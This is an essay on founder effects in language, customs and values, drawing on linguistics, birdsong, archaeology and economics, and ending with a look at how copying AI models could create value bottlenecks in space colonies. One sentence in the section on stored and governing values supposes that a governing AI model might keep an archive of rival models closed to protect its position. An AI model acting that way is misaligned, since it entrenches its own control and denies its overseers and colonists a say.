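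Cysouw and colleagues raised a related objection to Atkinson's term "phonemic diversity". Atkinson measured how many phonemes a language has, not how much its speakers differ. Speakers of a language with 80 phonemes can be just as uniform as speakers of one with 20. Atkinson replied that the choice of term does not matter to his argument, which requires only that small populations tend to have fewer phonemes. If so, the analogy with genetic sampling does not support his argument, which depends instead on some other process that makes small groups lose sounds.

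Speakers of the same language vary in how they pronounce each phoneme, and linguists call these variants allophones. English speakers, for example, differ in how they pronounce the d at the end of "bad". Hunley, Bowern and Healy suggest that a founder effect in language is more likely to appear in allophones, because a small group of settlers would take only some of the home community's variation with them. They expect such losses to have little effect on the number of phonemes. No database of allophones exists to test the idea, and Liberman doubts that researchers could easily build one, since pronunciations often differ by degrees.

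Values can resemble phonemes if a researcher counts the moral traditions settlers know, or genes if the researcher counts the ones they live by. A single settler who has studied several traditions could teach all of them to the next generation, but if that settler lives by only one, the colony begins with a single commitment. A small party is therefore much more likely to lose the people who hold a value than the knowledge that others once held it.

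### Do small groups have fewer sounds?

Founding parties could still lose phonemes if living in a small group changes how people speak or learn. Atkinson found that the number of speakers accounts for about 15 percent of the variation in his scores. Jennifer Hay and Laurie Bauer had reported in 2007 that languages with more speakers tend to have more phonemes, but said they could not explain why. One suggestion was that widely spoken languages attract more linguists, who then identify more phonemes. Hay and Bauer found the same link when they compared averages for whole language families, so it probably wasn't produced by a few heavily studied families.

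The link between population size and number of phonemes may not exist among groups as small as the first migrants. In the UPSID data, Cysouw and colleagues found almost no correlation between the number of speakers and the number of phonemes in small populations (r = 0.04). The correlation became significant only when they included languages with more than 100,000 speakers. Communities that large arose with farming, long after people had settled most of the world. Atkinson replied that European colonisation had changed the sizes of many small communities, and that there were too few such communities to detect a weak link. He may be right, but the theory still lacks evidence from small populations. In a reply to Liberman's 2011 post, the linguist Richard Sproat also asked why a few dozen migrants should have fewer sounds than the few hundred people they left.

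Genetic evidence for a chain of foundings is strong in the Pacific, so it might seem a good place to look for an answer. The linguist Peter Trudgill noted that Austronesian languages ended up with fewer phonemes the farther they spread across the ocean from their centre of dispersal. But he does not think migration alone reduces the number, and suggests a combination of social and linguistic causes. One candidate is a lack of contact, because an isolated language has fewer neighbours to borrow from, but the evidence is mixed. One statistical study found fewer phonemes where languages had less contact, while Creanza's team found that languages with more neighbours did not have more phonemes.

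### A model in which frontier groups lose sounds

Pérez-Losada and Fort agree that a language keeps all its phonemes when a community splits, so they added a separate process of loss. Their simulated world is a flat grid of a million squares, each 50 kilometres across, with no oceans or mountains. Each square has room for ten tribes of about 300 people, and everyone in a tribe speaks the same language. In each generation of 32 years, some tribes move to neighbouring squares, and the tribes in each square multiply until it is full. Each language loses a random phoneme at regular intervals, but only in squares that are not yet full, which are mostly at the front of the expansion.

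After about 73,000 simulated years, languages had fewer phonemes the farther they were from the origin. The slope matched the one observed in real languages if languages on the migration front lost a phoneme every 60 to 120 generations, or roughly every 1,900 to 3,800 years. The decline disappeared when Pérez-Losada and Fort removed this loss and let tribes only move, multiply and copy their parents' languages, so founding new settlements was not enough to produce the decline in the model.

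The model shows that Atkinson's idea could work, but it assumes the disputed step, that thinly settled groups lose phonemes. Nobody has measured how often this happens. Pérez-Losada and Fort adjusted the interval between losses until the slope came out right, much as geneticists had chosen the number and size of foundings in their simulated chain. The total number of phonemes matched only if the first emigrants' languages had 35 to 40. Starting with 66 to 76, as in present-day click languages, gave the right slope but too many phonemes everywhere.

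Loss in the model also depends on population density, not on the number of people who speak each language. Pérez-Losada and Fort say they chose density because founder models based on population size do not produce the decline. Hay and Bauer's correlation concerns numbers of speakers, so it supports the model only indirectly. The best direct support may come from vocabulary, since smaller populations seem to lose words faster. Phonemes could behave differently, because a word can disappear when people stop talking about its subject, while most phonemes occur in many words.

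In their 2016 paper, the same two researchers had reproduced the decline by assuming the opposite, that densely settled populations gain phonemes. They took the rate of gain from an earlier comparison of mainland southeast Asia, where languages average 41 phonemes, with the Andaman Islands, where they average 24. If both regions began with the same small number and the islands stayed there, mainland languages gained about one phoneme every 3,000 to 4,000 years. In this version, languages on the front have few phonemes because they gained few, rather than because the migrants lost them. Both versions predict the decline, so it can't be used to choose between them.

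In Pérez-Losada and Fort's simulation, the decline in phonemes was still visible after 300,000 years. They offer this as a reply to Hunley and others, who think that rapid sound changes would erase it. But once a square in the 2018 model is full, its languages never gain, lose or borrow a phoneme. The result shows that the decline can last if nothing disturbs it, but the critics object that real languages keep changing after the front has passed.

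### Isolation and the variety of languages

The newest worldwide comparison of languages and genes looks at how much languages differ from one another. In *An inverse correlation between structural linguistic and human genetic diversity*, Graff, Ringen and colleagues (2026) examined 333 features in 4,257 languages, such as whether a language has tones, the order of its words, and whether it uses the same word for "finger" and "hand". They divided the world's land into hexagons about 500 kilometres across and compared the variety of languages in each with the genetic diversity of people living there, using DNA from 5,737 people.

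Languages were more varied where people were less genetically diverse. A drop in genetic diversity about as large as the difference between coastal Tanzania and coastal Yemen went with a rise in language variety from 29 to 31 percent of the maximum. The estimated probability that lower genetic diversity goes with more varied languages was 99 percent, but it fell as low as 62 percent in a check that used a sparser set of languages, smaller hexagons and randomly shifted locations. In the main analysis, 21 percent of features were clearly more varied in areas with low genetic diversity, 9 percent were clearly less varied, and the rest showed no clear effect.

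Graff and colleagues attribute the pattern to isolation. Small, isolated groups lose genetic diversity while their languages develop separately, whereas contact mixes people's genes and makes neighbouring languages more alike. Their study concerns variety between communities, which isolation can increase even when everyone within each community speaks the same way. Colonies that lost contact with one another could therefore come to speak very differently even if no founding group had lost any sounds. The study does not test Atkinson's claim, because it does not count phonemes and its statistical model removes the worldwide decline in genetic diversity with distance from Africa.

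## Do customs and values show founder effects?

Some customs probably show founder effects, although the clearest cases are in birdsong. Researchers have found that stone tools became less varied and canoes lost some features along ancient migration routes, but other explanations fit about as well as a chain of small foundings. There is less evidence on values. Economists report that societies have less varied values the farther their ancestors travelled from Africa, but nobody seems to have measured values along a chain of settlements with identifiable founders. People also pass on values in ways that can remove variety much faster than a small founding party does.

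### How people pass on values

Two books set out the mathematics of how cultural inheritance differs from genetic inheritance: *Cultural Transmission and Evolution* (1981), by Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, and *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson. The archaeologist Stephen Shennan credits all four with working out how population genetics theory has to change before it can apply to culture.

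Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman distinguish learning from parents, from other adults and from people of the same age. Only learning from parents closely resembles genetic inheritance, because parents have a few children each, while a teacher may have hundreds of pupils. If a colony of 1,000 picks ten members at random as teachers in each generation, and every child adopts the values of one teacher, diversity falls by 10 percent a generation, as it would in a colony of ten. If each child instead copied a random member of the colony, diversity would fall by 0.1 percent a generation. A large colony can therefore remain in a bottleneck for as long as it has few teachers.

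Learning a value from several people, by contrast, can quickly make opinions more alike. Some values are a matter of degree, such as how much of their income people owe to the community, and a learner may settle on the average of what others think. Suppose opinions have a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 20 percentage points, and each newcomer averages the opinions of four people picked at random. The spread halves with every round of learning, to 10 points, then 5, then 2.5. Three rounds remove 98 percent of the variance (the square of the standard deviation), while a founding by twenty people removes only 5 percent. Opinions stay varied in real populations because people misunderstand each other, prefer some teachers to others and think for themselves.

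People also change what they have learned and pass on the new version, which Boyd and Richerson call guided variation. Unlike genetic mutations, these changes tend to go in a particular direction. If the colonists of ten worlds all find that shared childcare leaves more people free to work, all ten colonies may come to approve of it, even if none of the founders did. Colonies may therefore resemble each other because they faced similar problems rather than because they had similar founders.

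### Conformity

Boyd and Richerson use "conformity" in a precise sense. If 60 percent of a group hold a view and 60 percent of newcomers adopt it, the newcomers are simply copying at random. They are conforming if more than 60 percent adopt it. In the simplest version of the model, each newcomer looks at three people, and the share p who hold the view changes in each round to

p + Dp(1 − p)(2p − 1)

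D measures the strength of conformity. At D = 0, the newcomer copies one of the three at random, and at D = 1, the newcomer always adopts the view held by at least two of them. The last factor, 2p − 1, is positive when a majority holds the view and negative when a minority does, so conformity makes the majority view more common over time.

Suppose 12 of a colony's 20 founders hold view A, the other 8 hold view B, and the colony grows large at once.

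| Share holding view A after | 0 rounds | 2 rounds | 4 rounds | 6 rounds | 20 rounds | 32 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No conformity (D = 0) | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Weak conformity (D = 0.2) | 60% | 62% | 64% | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| Full conformity (D = 1) | 60% | 72% | 90% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

With full conformity, diversity (H) falls from 0.48 to less than 0.01 in six rounds. Thirty successive foundings by twenty people each, without conformity, leave more diversity than that. If a conformist colony then sends out settlers, every later colony starts out uniform, however many people go.

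A home population can be split 60–40 between two views even if its people conform, because they conform to those around them. A large society has many towns and circles of friends, and nearly everyone may hold view A in some of them and view B in others. Twenty people on a ship are more like a single circle of friends, where one view usually prevails.

Conformity also reduces variety across colonies, which random sampling alone does not do when every colony is settled directly from the same home population. Suppose 60 percent of the home population holds view A and 40 percent holds view B, and many ships leave to found colonies, each carrying twenty people picked at random. If every colony adopts its founders' majority view, with ties decided by chance, about 81 percent of the colonies become all A and 19 percent all B. Two people from different colonies then disagree 30 percent of the time,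 compared with 48 percent for two people at home.

When settlers conform to the majority in their colony, larger crews make the colonies more alike. With 200 founders per ship, B has the majority in only about one colony in 500, so nearly every colony ends up all A, the majority view at home. Without conformity, larger crews preserve more variety inside each colony. A planner who wants varied colonies therefore needs to know how people will learn after landing before deciding how many to send.

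People copy those they admire as well as the majority, so an admired founder in the minority can win over the rest. The result then depends on one or two people, as in the earlier example of a captain whose values half the colony adopted. Prestige can therefore make colonies differ more from one another while making each more uniform.

### People who choose to leave

Most emigrants are volunteers rather than a random sample, and their reasons for leaving often involve their values. Suppose 10 percent of people at home think that personal freedom matters more than equality, and that they are five times as likely as anyone else to volunteer for a colony. They would make up 36 percent of the volunteers, and because their view was rare at home, H on this question would rise from 0.18 to 0.46. If half the people at home held the view, 83 percent of the volunteers would hold it, and H would fall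 from 0.50 to 0.28. Self-selection can therefore make a colony more varied than its home population on some questions and less varied on others.

A larger founding group reduces the effect of chance but not of self-selection, because 2,000 volunteers have on average the same mix of values as twenty. The effect of self-selection builds up quickly when each colony founds the next. If people who put freedom first are five times as likely to leave each colony, and children keep their parents' view, the share who hold it rises from 10 percent at home to 36 percent in the first colony, 74 percent in the second and 93 percent in the third. Random sampling would leave the average share at 10 percent however many foundings there were. The same kind of sorting gathered fast toads at the front of their spread across Australia.

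A congregation of a hundred that emigrates to practise its religion counts as a single founder on religious questions because its members share the same beliefs, though they may disagree about how to raise children or divide land. The effective number of founders can therefore differ from one value to another within the same group.

### Knowledge of a value and commitment to it

A small group of settlers is more likely to lack followers of a value than to lack all knowledge of it. If 1 percent of people at home live by a moral tradition and 30 percent can describe it, twenty randomly chosen settlers will probably include no followers but will almost certainly include someone who can describe it. A single book would also preserve the description.

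Such knowledge might let a later generation revive the tradition, but conformity makes this hard. Suppose 1 percent of the colonists read the book and adopt its values. If the next round of newcomers copy at random, the tradition's share stays at 1 percent on average, but if they fully conform, it falls to 0.03 percent. To recover, the tradition would need some advantage, such as admired followers, good arguments or a separate community where its followers are the majority.

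A book is also of little use to readers who lack the background to understand it. Madsen and Lipo (2014), in *Behavioral Modernity and the Cultural Transmission of Structured Information*, simulated this problem for practical knowledge. They arranged skills and ideas in branching trees, and nobody could copy an item without already having the ones it depended on. They varied the probability that a learner who lacked a prerequisite would be taught it instead. Populations built up richer knowledge when teaching was common and people also innovated. A legal or religious tradition has similar prerequisites, so a colony might need teachers as well as texts.

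### Chaffinches and mynas

Learned birdsong is one of the simplest cultural traits to study. A young chaffinch learns its song by listening to other males, and each male sings only a few song types, so a small group of birds knows only some of the syllables found in a large population. Birdsong therefore fits the genetic model better than phonemes do, because nearly every speaker of a language knows all of its phonemes.

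Chaffinches from New Zealand settled the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres to the east, around 1900. In 1987, Baker and Jenkins reported that the island birds had a much smaller pool of syllables than the New Zealand birds, and suggested that only a few birds had made the crossing. A founder effect is a plausible explanation because the move was recent and the islands are far away. But nobody recorded how many birds arrived, and Baker and Jenkins inferred the small number from the songs, so the songs cannot also confirm it.

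Chaffinches, which spread from mainland Europe to the Atlantic islands over roughly the past million years, show a more complicated pattern. *The progressive loss of syntactical structure in bird song along an island colonization chain* (2013) compared songs from twelve mainland and island populations. Syllables varied somewhat more in some populations than in others, but living on an island did not predict the difference. Syllable order did change along the chain. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *How a bird forgot its mother tongue*, mainland birds sing in the traditional pattern, while those in the Canary Islands, the last islands colonized, sing without one.

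So the chaffinches lost a rule at each step without losing variety in their syllables. Song without a fixed order may even be less predictable than the original. Time could explain the difference from the Chathams, because copying errors create new syllables, and the Atlantic populations have had far longer to replace any that their founders lacked. Similarly, a colony could keep a wide range of opinions about particular questions while losing the tradition that once connected them.

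Birds that people have introduced to new countries provide further tests. The British Ornithologists' Union website describes a comparison of introduced common mynas with native ones. The introduced birds had fewer unique songs, with fewer syllables and fewer changes between syllables. The researchers had predicted that a bottleneck would have this effect, but birds in a new country also hear different neighbours and sounds, which could affect what they learn.

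### Handaxes

Handaxes are roughly teardrop-shaped stone tools that extinct relatives of modern humans made by striking flakes from both sides of a stone. The oldest come from eastern and southern Africa and are about 1.7 to 1.6 million years old. By half a million years ago, people were also making them in Europe, the Near East and India. Archaeologists call the tradition that produced them Acheulean. In *Acheulean variability and hominin dispersals* (2008), Stephen Lycett and Noreen von Cramon-Taubadel tested whether handaxe-making had spread through serial foundings.

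They measured how much the handaxes from each site varied in shape, after adjusting for size, and compared this variation with the site's distance from Africa along a likely route. Shape varied less at more distant sites. Summarising the result in *Understanding Ancient Hominin Dispersals Using Artefactual Data*, Lycett (2009) reports that distance accounted for about 45 to 50 percent of the differences in variability. The 2008 paper also suggested that some groups without handaxes, including those in much of eastern Asia, had become too small to keep up the craft.

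In 2009, Lycett used measurements of 255 handaxes from ten sites to build a family tree, and the African sites fell near its base. African handaxes separated from the others in 98 percent of 10,000 trees that he built from resampled data. A tree based on types of stone fitted much worse, so differences in material probably don't explain the pattern. This supports a spread from Africa, but a few large migrations could produce such a tree as easily as many small ones.

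In *Journeys in Space and Time*, McNabb disputes the founder effect. He compared three collections of handaxes, each about half a million years old. Using a simplified version of Lycett's measure, he found a variance of 0.042 at Boxgrove in England, 0.075 at Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania and 0.142 at the Cave of Hearths in South Africa. Boxgrove is the farthest from Olduvai and the least varied, as expected from a chain of foundings. But the Boxgrove tools accumulated within about a century, and McNabb thinks a small group with a strong tradition made them. At the other two sites, more than one group may have made the tools, over much longer periods.

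Differences in time span seriously complicate any comparison of cultural diversity. Handaxes made by one group over a century will usually vary less than a mixture made by many groups over thousands of years, even if the groups were equally varied. Similarly, a survey of one village should not be compared with the combined customs of a whole country. When McNabb plotted the 2008 measurements against the ages of the sites, he found no decline over time. The two oldest sites, one at Olduvai and one in India, were at opposite ends of the range of variability.

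McNabb also argues that handaxe shapes were never neutral, since every maker grew up watching others and learned a preferred design. This goes too far, because copying elders is how a founder effect would pass from one generation to the next. Copying becomes selection only if makers prefer some of the available designs over others. But *Acheulean variation and selection* (2008) found that drift alone does not explain the symmetry of handaxes, which suggests that makers favoured symmetry for practical or social reasons.

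McNabb's stronger objection is that a maker can rediscover a lost shape by striking a stone differently, whereas a lost gene variant rarely returns. He points to later English sites with the pointed shapes that are scarce at Boxgrove. But his samples were small, with 24 to 37 tools from each site or group of sites, and he did not use the same sites or the full method of the 2008 study. His results therefore cast doubt on the founder effect but do not rule it out.

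Hosfield et al., in *Less of a Birds Song than a Hard Rock Ensemble*, describe an argument by Corbey and colleagues that genes controlled the basic design of handaxes and social learning only refined it. Corbey and colleagues reason that if makers had passed on the design mainly by culture, copying errors would have changed the tools much more over so long a period. If they are right, a decline in handaxe variety with distance would be partly genetic and would be weaker evidence about customs.

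### Polynesian canoes

Polynesia offers a better test, because people settled its islands in a roughly known order and their genes show a chain of bottlenecks. In *Natural selection and cultural rates of change*, Rogers and Ehrlich (2008) used a survey of Pacific boats published in 1936 to record which of 134 features occurred in the canoes of Fiji and ten Polynesian island groups. They concluded that features that affect how a canoe sails changed more slowly than decorations, probably because a crew can drown if its canoe is badly designed.

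A year later, Rogers, Feldman and Ehrlich (2009), in *Inferring population histories using cultural data*, applied methods from population genetics to canoe designs. They identified Fiji as the region of origin, inferred a settlement sequence, and reported a serial founder effect and signs of later exchange between islands. The results were stronger for practical features than for decorations, which is surprising because a founder effect should be easiest to see in traits that selection does not influence. Rogers and colleagues suggest that islanders changed their decorations quickly to distinguish themselves from their neighbours, which would have hidden any earlier pattern.

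Beheim and Bell (2011), in *Inheritance, ecology and the evolution of the canoes of east Oceania*, reanalyzed the same survey. They merged or removed features that overlapped or made little practical sense, leaving 65, and compared 27 statistical models of where each feature occurred. The best four models, which together had 99 percent of the weight of evidence, all combined ancestry with local conditions. The leading model used only the order of settlement and the type of island. None of the models explained the decorations well.

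Islands settled later have fewer of the 65 recorded features. Fiji has 34, while Hawaii and New Zealand, which were settled last, have 24 and 23. But Hawaii and New Zealand are also large and mountainous, with plentiful timber. Trees in New Zealand were so big that a single hull could be stable without an outrigger, the float that keeps a narrow canoe upright. The Maori gave up building outriggers and reused some of the old words for parts of their single-hulled canoes. They had a good reason to abandon the design, and nothing suggests that the founders had forgotten it.

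The list of features may also be biased. Beheim and Bell note that neither Hawaii nor New Zealand lacked canoe designs, but researchers who trace designs across the whole region may leave out those found only at its edges, which would make the last islands settled seem to have fewer designs than they had. A survey of values could similarly miss new disagreements among colonists if it asked them only about Earth's controversies.

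Builders also copied designs from other islands. Fijians adopted a rig from Micronesia for their large double canoes, which then became the model for canoes in Tonga and Samoa. People in the Society Islands hired builders from the Tuamotus. According to *Cultural transmission, networks, and clusters among Austronesian-speaking peoples*, neither practical nor decorative features fit a simple family tree. The canoes show that settlers brought traditions with them, but it remains unclear how much the small size of their parties reduced the variety they brought.

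### Lost skills in Tasmania

A small colony might lose customs even if its founders brought all of them. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made this argument in 2004 about Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians had a much simpler set of tools than people on the mainland. Archaeologists have found that their ancestors once made bone tools and ate fish. Henrich proposed that the isolated population was too small to maintain its more difficult skills.

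In his model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most fall short, but a few get lucky or find an improvement. With N learners, average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, β is how much the copies vary, and ln N is the natural logarithm of N. A larger group is more likely to include somebody who does better than the expert, so average skill can rise even though most people are worse than the person they copied. A group needs about 620 learners to keep a skill at the same level if α is seven times β, and about 4,500 for a harder skill where α is nine times β.

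A small colony can lose skills regardless of which founders happened to leave. A party of fifty could include an expert in every craft and still lose the harder crafts within a few generations, while a larger party with the same experts might keep them. The colony's size after landing and its contact with other groups that can supply teachers matter more than the number of people who first arrived.

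Madsen and Lipo cite several experiments in which people who could learn from more people accumulated more complex skills. They also cite comparisons by Collard and colleagues, who found little connection between the size of real populations and their cultural diversity. Madsen and Lipo conclude that population size matters in mathematical models but that other factors often outweigh it in practice. Critics of Henrich's explanation point out that Tasmanians may have had good reasons to stop fishing, for instance if hunting seals and land animals gave them more food for the same effort. As with Maori outriggers, the loss of a custom is not evidence that people were unable to keep it.

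Most values are easier to copy than the skill of making bone tools. A child can learn that people should share food without being taught by an expert, so a small colony is unlikely to lose that rule through poor copying. A system of courts with centuries of precedent is more like a difficult craft, because people have to practise it to pass it on. If Henrich's model applies to values, it applies best to traditions like this one. A small colony could forget how to run a fair trial even if its people still believed in fair trials.

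### How much values differ between countries

Surveys of values can show how much people disagree between countries and how much within them. Bell, Richerson and McElreath (2009), in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope for the evolution of large-scale human prosociality*, used such data to calculate a cultural FST for neighbouring populations and compared it with the genetic one. They wanted to know whether competition between large groups could have shaped human cooperation. Selection between groups can only have this effect if the groups differ.

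They found much greater differences in culture than in genes. Cognition and Culture's *The cultural group selection hypothesis* quotes their view that the cultural estimates are probably too low. Their result suggests that neighbouring societies can keep different values even when migration has made them genetically similar. Migrants bring their genes with them, but they or their children may adopt local values.

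A cultural FST can be small even when the difference between two countries seems large. If 60 percent of people in one country and 40 percent in another agree with a statement, and the countries have equal populations, FST is only 0.04, so 96 percent of the diversity is within the countries. Even if the figures were 80 percent and 20 percent, FST would be 0.36, and 64 percent of the diversity would still be within the countries.

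A high FST also does not show whether the original settlers caused the difference. Conformity could have enlarged a small initial gap, or governments could have taught different values in their schools. Bell and colleagues did not set out to separate founder effects from these other causes.

### Distance from Africa and the variety of values

The best-known claim linking migration out of Africa to the character of modern societies comes from the economists Quamrul Ashraf and Oded Galor, who argued in a 2013 article that a country's genetic diversity affects its prosperity. On their account, populations nearer Africa vary more in their abilities and preferences, which helps them innovate but makes trust and cooperation harder. Countries with intermediate diversity should therefore do best. Ashraf and Galor had no direct genetic measurements for most countries, so they predicted diversity from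 how far people's ancestors had travelled.

Geneticists and anthropologists objected to several steps of this argument. The genetic variants used to measure the decline mostly have no known effect on behaviour, so a loss of variety in them need not mean a loss of variety in preferences. They also questioned the historical data, especially the estimates of population density in 1500 that Ashraf and Galor used to measure early prosperity. And they warned that people could use a supposed ideal level of genetic diversity to justify discrimination or worse.

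Ashraf and Galor replied that genetic diversity is a proxy for diversity of every kind, including diversity in cultural traits. This answers the complaint that they had no gene for trust, but they still need separate evidence that preferences are more varied nearer Africa. The claim about trust is even harder to support. Countries at similar distances from Africa often share a continent, neighbours and much of their history, so they are not independent observations, a problem that also affected the work on phonemes. Economists have also linked low trust in parts of Africa to the slave trade, which affected societies long after any ancient founding.

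In *The Impact of the Prehistoric Out of Africa Migration on Cultural Diversity*, Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2023) have since looked for the missing evidence on culture in a catalogue of 958 oral traditions from around the world. They found that ethnic groups farther from East Africa along the migration routes had less varied folklore. But the catalogue lists only the stories each group tells, not how many members know each story or whether they disagree about its moral. Some groups may also have longer lists because they had more neighbours to borrow from or because more folklorists visited them.

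Galor, Klemp and Wainstock (2024), in *Roots of Cultural Diversity*, extended the work to music and to the norms, values and attitudes of people in modern societies. All of these were less diverse in societies whose ancestors had travelled farther from Africa. This comes closest to a direct test of the idea that values lose variety through serial founding. The result appeared in a discussion paper, which economists use to circulate preliminary work, and other researchers need to check it with other data.

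Even if the pattern is real, small founding parties may not be the cause, because people have had a very long time to invent new values. Suppose that one person in a thousand adopts a new value system each generation, as in the earlier example, and that a colony quickly grows so large that drift hardly matters. If a generation is 25 years, only about 2 percent of the diversity lost in a founding 50,000 years ago would still be missing today. For a founding 15,000 years ago, about when people were spreading through the Americas, the figure would be 30 percent. If innovation were ten times as common, almost all the lost diversity would have been restored in both cases.

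For a founder effect to last that long, people would have to invent new values very rarely, or something would have to keep restoring the original difference. Conformity could suppress new values, but it would suppress them near Africa as well. Isolation is a more promising explanation, because societies at the far end of the route may have had fewer neighbours to learn from for thousands of years. Their values would then be less varied because of where they lived, rather than because they had few founders.

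Neither of these studies follows settlements whose founders are on record, and no published study appears to have measured the diversity of values in a series of colonies, each founded by settlers from an earlier one. Researchers could try this in Polynesia, where archaeology and genetics already give much of the order of settlement. But a survey there today would also reflect the effects of two centuries of missionaries, colonial governments and migration. A cleaner test would survey the founders before they left, then ask their descendants in each colony the same questions.

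## Does copying AI systems create a founder bottleneck?

A ship carrying a million copies of one AI model has a single founder in terms of value diversity. All the copies inherit their values from the same trained model, so H is zero when they arrive, even if the copies later diverge. The diversity at founding depends on the number of independent value lineages aboard, and whoever loads the ship may have far more freedom over that number than over the size of a human crew.

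### Counting lineages

Copies matter only because they change how much influence each lineage has. Consider a crew of a million systems from ten lineages that acquired their values independently. If 910,000 of the crew are copies of one model and the other nine models have 10,000 copies each, two systems picked at random belong to the same lineage 83 percent of the time. The effective number of founders, which is the inverse of that probability, is about 1.2. It would be ten if every model had the same number of copies, whether that was 100,000 or one. A lineage's influence may also not be proportional to its number of copies, since a single system that writes the laws could have more influence than 100,000 that run the mines.

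A colony of software can avoid a founder bottleneck by sending an exact copy of everything it has. Human emigrants are only a sample of their colony, so a chain of foundings by twenty people each cuts H from 0.9 to about 0.19 by the thirtieth colony. If every software colony passes on all its lineages in the same proportions, the thirtieth starts with the same diversity as the first. A lineage disappears only if somebody leaves it out or its copies fail.

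### Four ways to load the ships

Suppose again that people at home divide equally among ten value systems, so that H₀ is 0.9, and that each separately trained model holds one of the ten, picked at random. The senders could put the same model on every ship, draw a different model for each ship, put a proportional mix on every ship, or send a full archive of models and human records. An archive's result depends on which of its models the colony runs, so that option has two rows in the table.

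| What each ship carries | Two systems in the same colony differ | Two systems in different colonies differ |
|---|---|---|
| The same single model | 0 | 0 |
| One model, drawn separately for each ship | 0 | 0.90 |
| All ten value systems in equal shares | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Full archive, with the same single model in charge everywhere | 0 | 0 |
| Full archive, with all ten value systems sharing control equally | 0.90 | 0.90 |

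If every ship carries the same model, each value system has a one in ten chance of becoming the only one in every colony. Drawing a model separately for each ship would still leave each colony with a single value system, but with thirty ships, an average of 9.6 of the ten value systems would survive somewhere.

But thirty separate draws require many separately trained models. If only three exist and every ship takes one at random, systems in two colonies differ on average only 60 percent of the time. Most of the loss then happens during training, before any ship has left.

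A proportional mix preserves all the diversity inside each colony, and FST is zero because every colony has the same mix. But thirty identical mixtures might disappoint a planner who hoped that the colonies would try different ways of life. Ten models drawn at random would preserve slightly less diversity, with an H of 0.81 inside each colony, because some value systems would turn up more than once and others would be missing.

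### Stored values and governing values

A colony could store every AI model ever trained and the contents of every library on Earth, and still have one model make every decision. It would then hold a record of many values without acting on them, just as a human settler can read about a moral tradition without living by it.

An archived model is more useful than a book because anyone who starts it up gets a working system that holds its values. But somebody still has to start it and give it a say in the colony's decisions. If the governing model handed half of a colony's decision-making posts to the ten archived value systems in equal shares, H would rise from zero to about 0.68. If it left them switched off, H would stay at zero. Both colonies would have the same cargo, so a ship's cargo list is not enough to predict how diverse the colony's values will be.

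A colony could train new models on human records, which could help recover values that no archived model holds. The results would depend on which traditions the records cover well and on who chose the training methods. A governing model might also have reason to keep the archive closed, because opening it would create rivals. Senders who want the archive to matter therefore have to decide before launch who may open it and when.

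### The weight of variety

Human founding parties are small partly because every extra settler needs food, air and room. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimated how little a software colony might weigh. Their design is a 30-gram self-copying machine that would land on a planet or asteroid and build everything else from local material. DNA can hold about 9 × 10²⁰ bits per gram, and they expect the AI and its blueprints to need no more than a few grams.

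At that density, storage places almost no limit on variety. A gram of DNA could hold more than 50 million two-terabyte models.

The extra gram would add to the launch mass, since the machine has to carry fuel to slow down at its destination. A fusion-powered probe travelling at 80 percent of the speed of light needs about 450 kilograms at launch for every gram it lands. But one more gram on a 30-gram machine raises the launch mass by only about 3 percent. Running many models would take more computers than running one, but the colony could build them after landing.

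Chance could still cause a bottleneck in transit. Armstrong and Sandberg would send 40 probes to each galaxy at 99 percent of the speed of light, because on the longest journeys they expect collisions with dust to destroy all but about one in 31. If each probe carried a different model, only one might survive, and the colony would start with that model alone. Putting every model on every probe avoids this problem.

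### Two steps from home

Under Armstrong and Sandberg's launch plan, almost every colony would be only two or three foundings from home. The solar system would send probes directly to every galaxy within reach, which is more than four billion galaxies if the probes travel at 99 percent of the speed of light. The probes that arrived would build up an energy supply, then launch more probes to nearly every star in their galaxy at about the same time.

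If each founding used twenty randomly drawn lineages, H inside a colony would be 0.81 after two foundings. Two AI systems from different stars in the same galaxy would differ 86 percent of the time, and two from different galaxies 90 percent of the time. With only two foundings, even small crews would keep most of the diversity.

The pattern cannot help if each crew has only one founder. Suppose each galaxy receives one separately drawn model, which is then copied to all its stars. Colonies in the same galaxy would have identical values, and the nearest colony with different values could be millions of light years away. Armstrong and Sandberg mention that senders might save energy by aiming at clusters or superclusters of galaxies and spreading out from there. That would add another founding event and make a much larger region depend on the same draw.

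Routes with fewer steps also leave less room for selection. Hanson's argument about the race for the stars assumes a long series of short hops. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that two steps give values far less opportunity to evolve in the direction Hanson describes. If they are right, the decision about what to put aboard would matter more than in Hanson's version, because competition along the way would do less to override it.

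### Reasons to send one model anyway

Since carrying a variety of models adds so little weight, a bottleneck would mostly come from decisions made at home. A government that wanted every colony to share its aims could load a single model onto its probes and stop anyone else from launching. Armstrong and Sandberg think direct launches make it more plausible that a single civilisation could keep the same motives across all its colonies, and note that a single decision-maker could set the probes' programming. They also describe "police probes", which a dominant group might send everywhere first to prevent smaller groups from escaping or settling on their own.

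But they expect many groups to want to go, including religious movements, space enthusiasts, utilitarians who want to spread happiness, and people fleeing from those in power. A few probes would be enough to escape, and the energy required becomes easier to obtain as a civilisation grows richer. The number of lineages that leave could therefore depend on how soon the dominant group acts.

Caution, like a wish for control, could lead a sender to choose a single model. Each extra model needs its own safety tests, and ten models with conflicting values might cooperate badly in a colony that nobody can repair from home. Even a sender who cared about diversity could reasonably send only the model it trusted most.

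Competition could produce uniformity even if nobody wanted it. If one model builds colonies faster or more cheaply than the rest, a hundred independent senders may all choose it.

### Hanson's clans

Robin Hanson worked out a similar case in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. An em, short for emulation, is a computer model of a person's brain, built from a scan, that can do the person's work. Ems multiply by making exact copies of themselves, usually for a purpose they have agreed to beforehand. Hanson expects competition to produce a population of billions, perhaps trillions, mostly copies of the thousand or so people best suited to the work. He calls all the copies of one person a clan. His ems stay on Earth because they think so fast that travel to other planets would seem to take far too long, but a ship full of ems would also consist mostly of copies of relatively few people.

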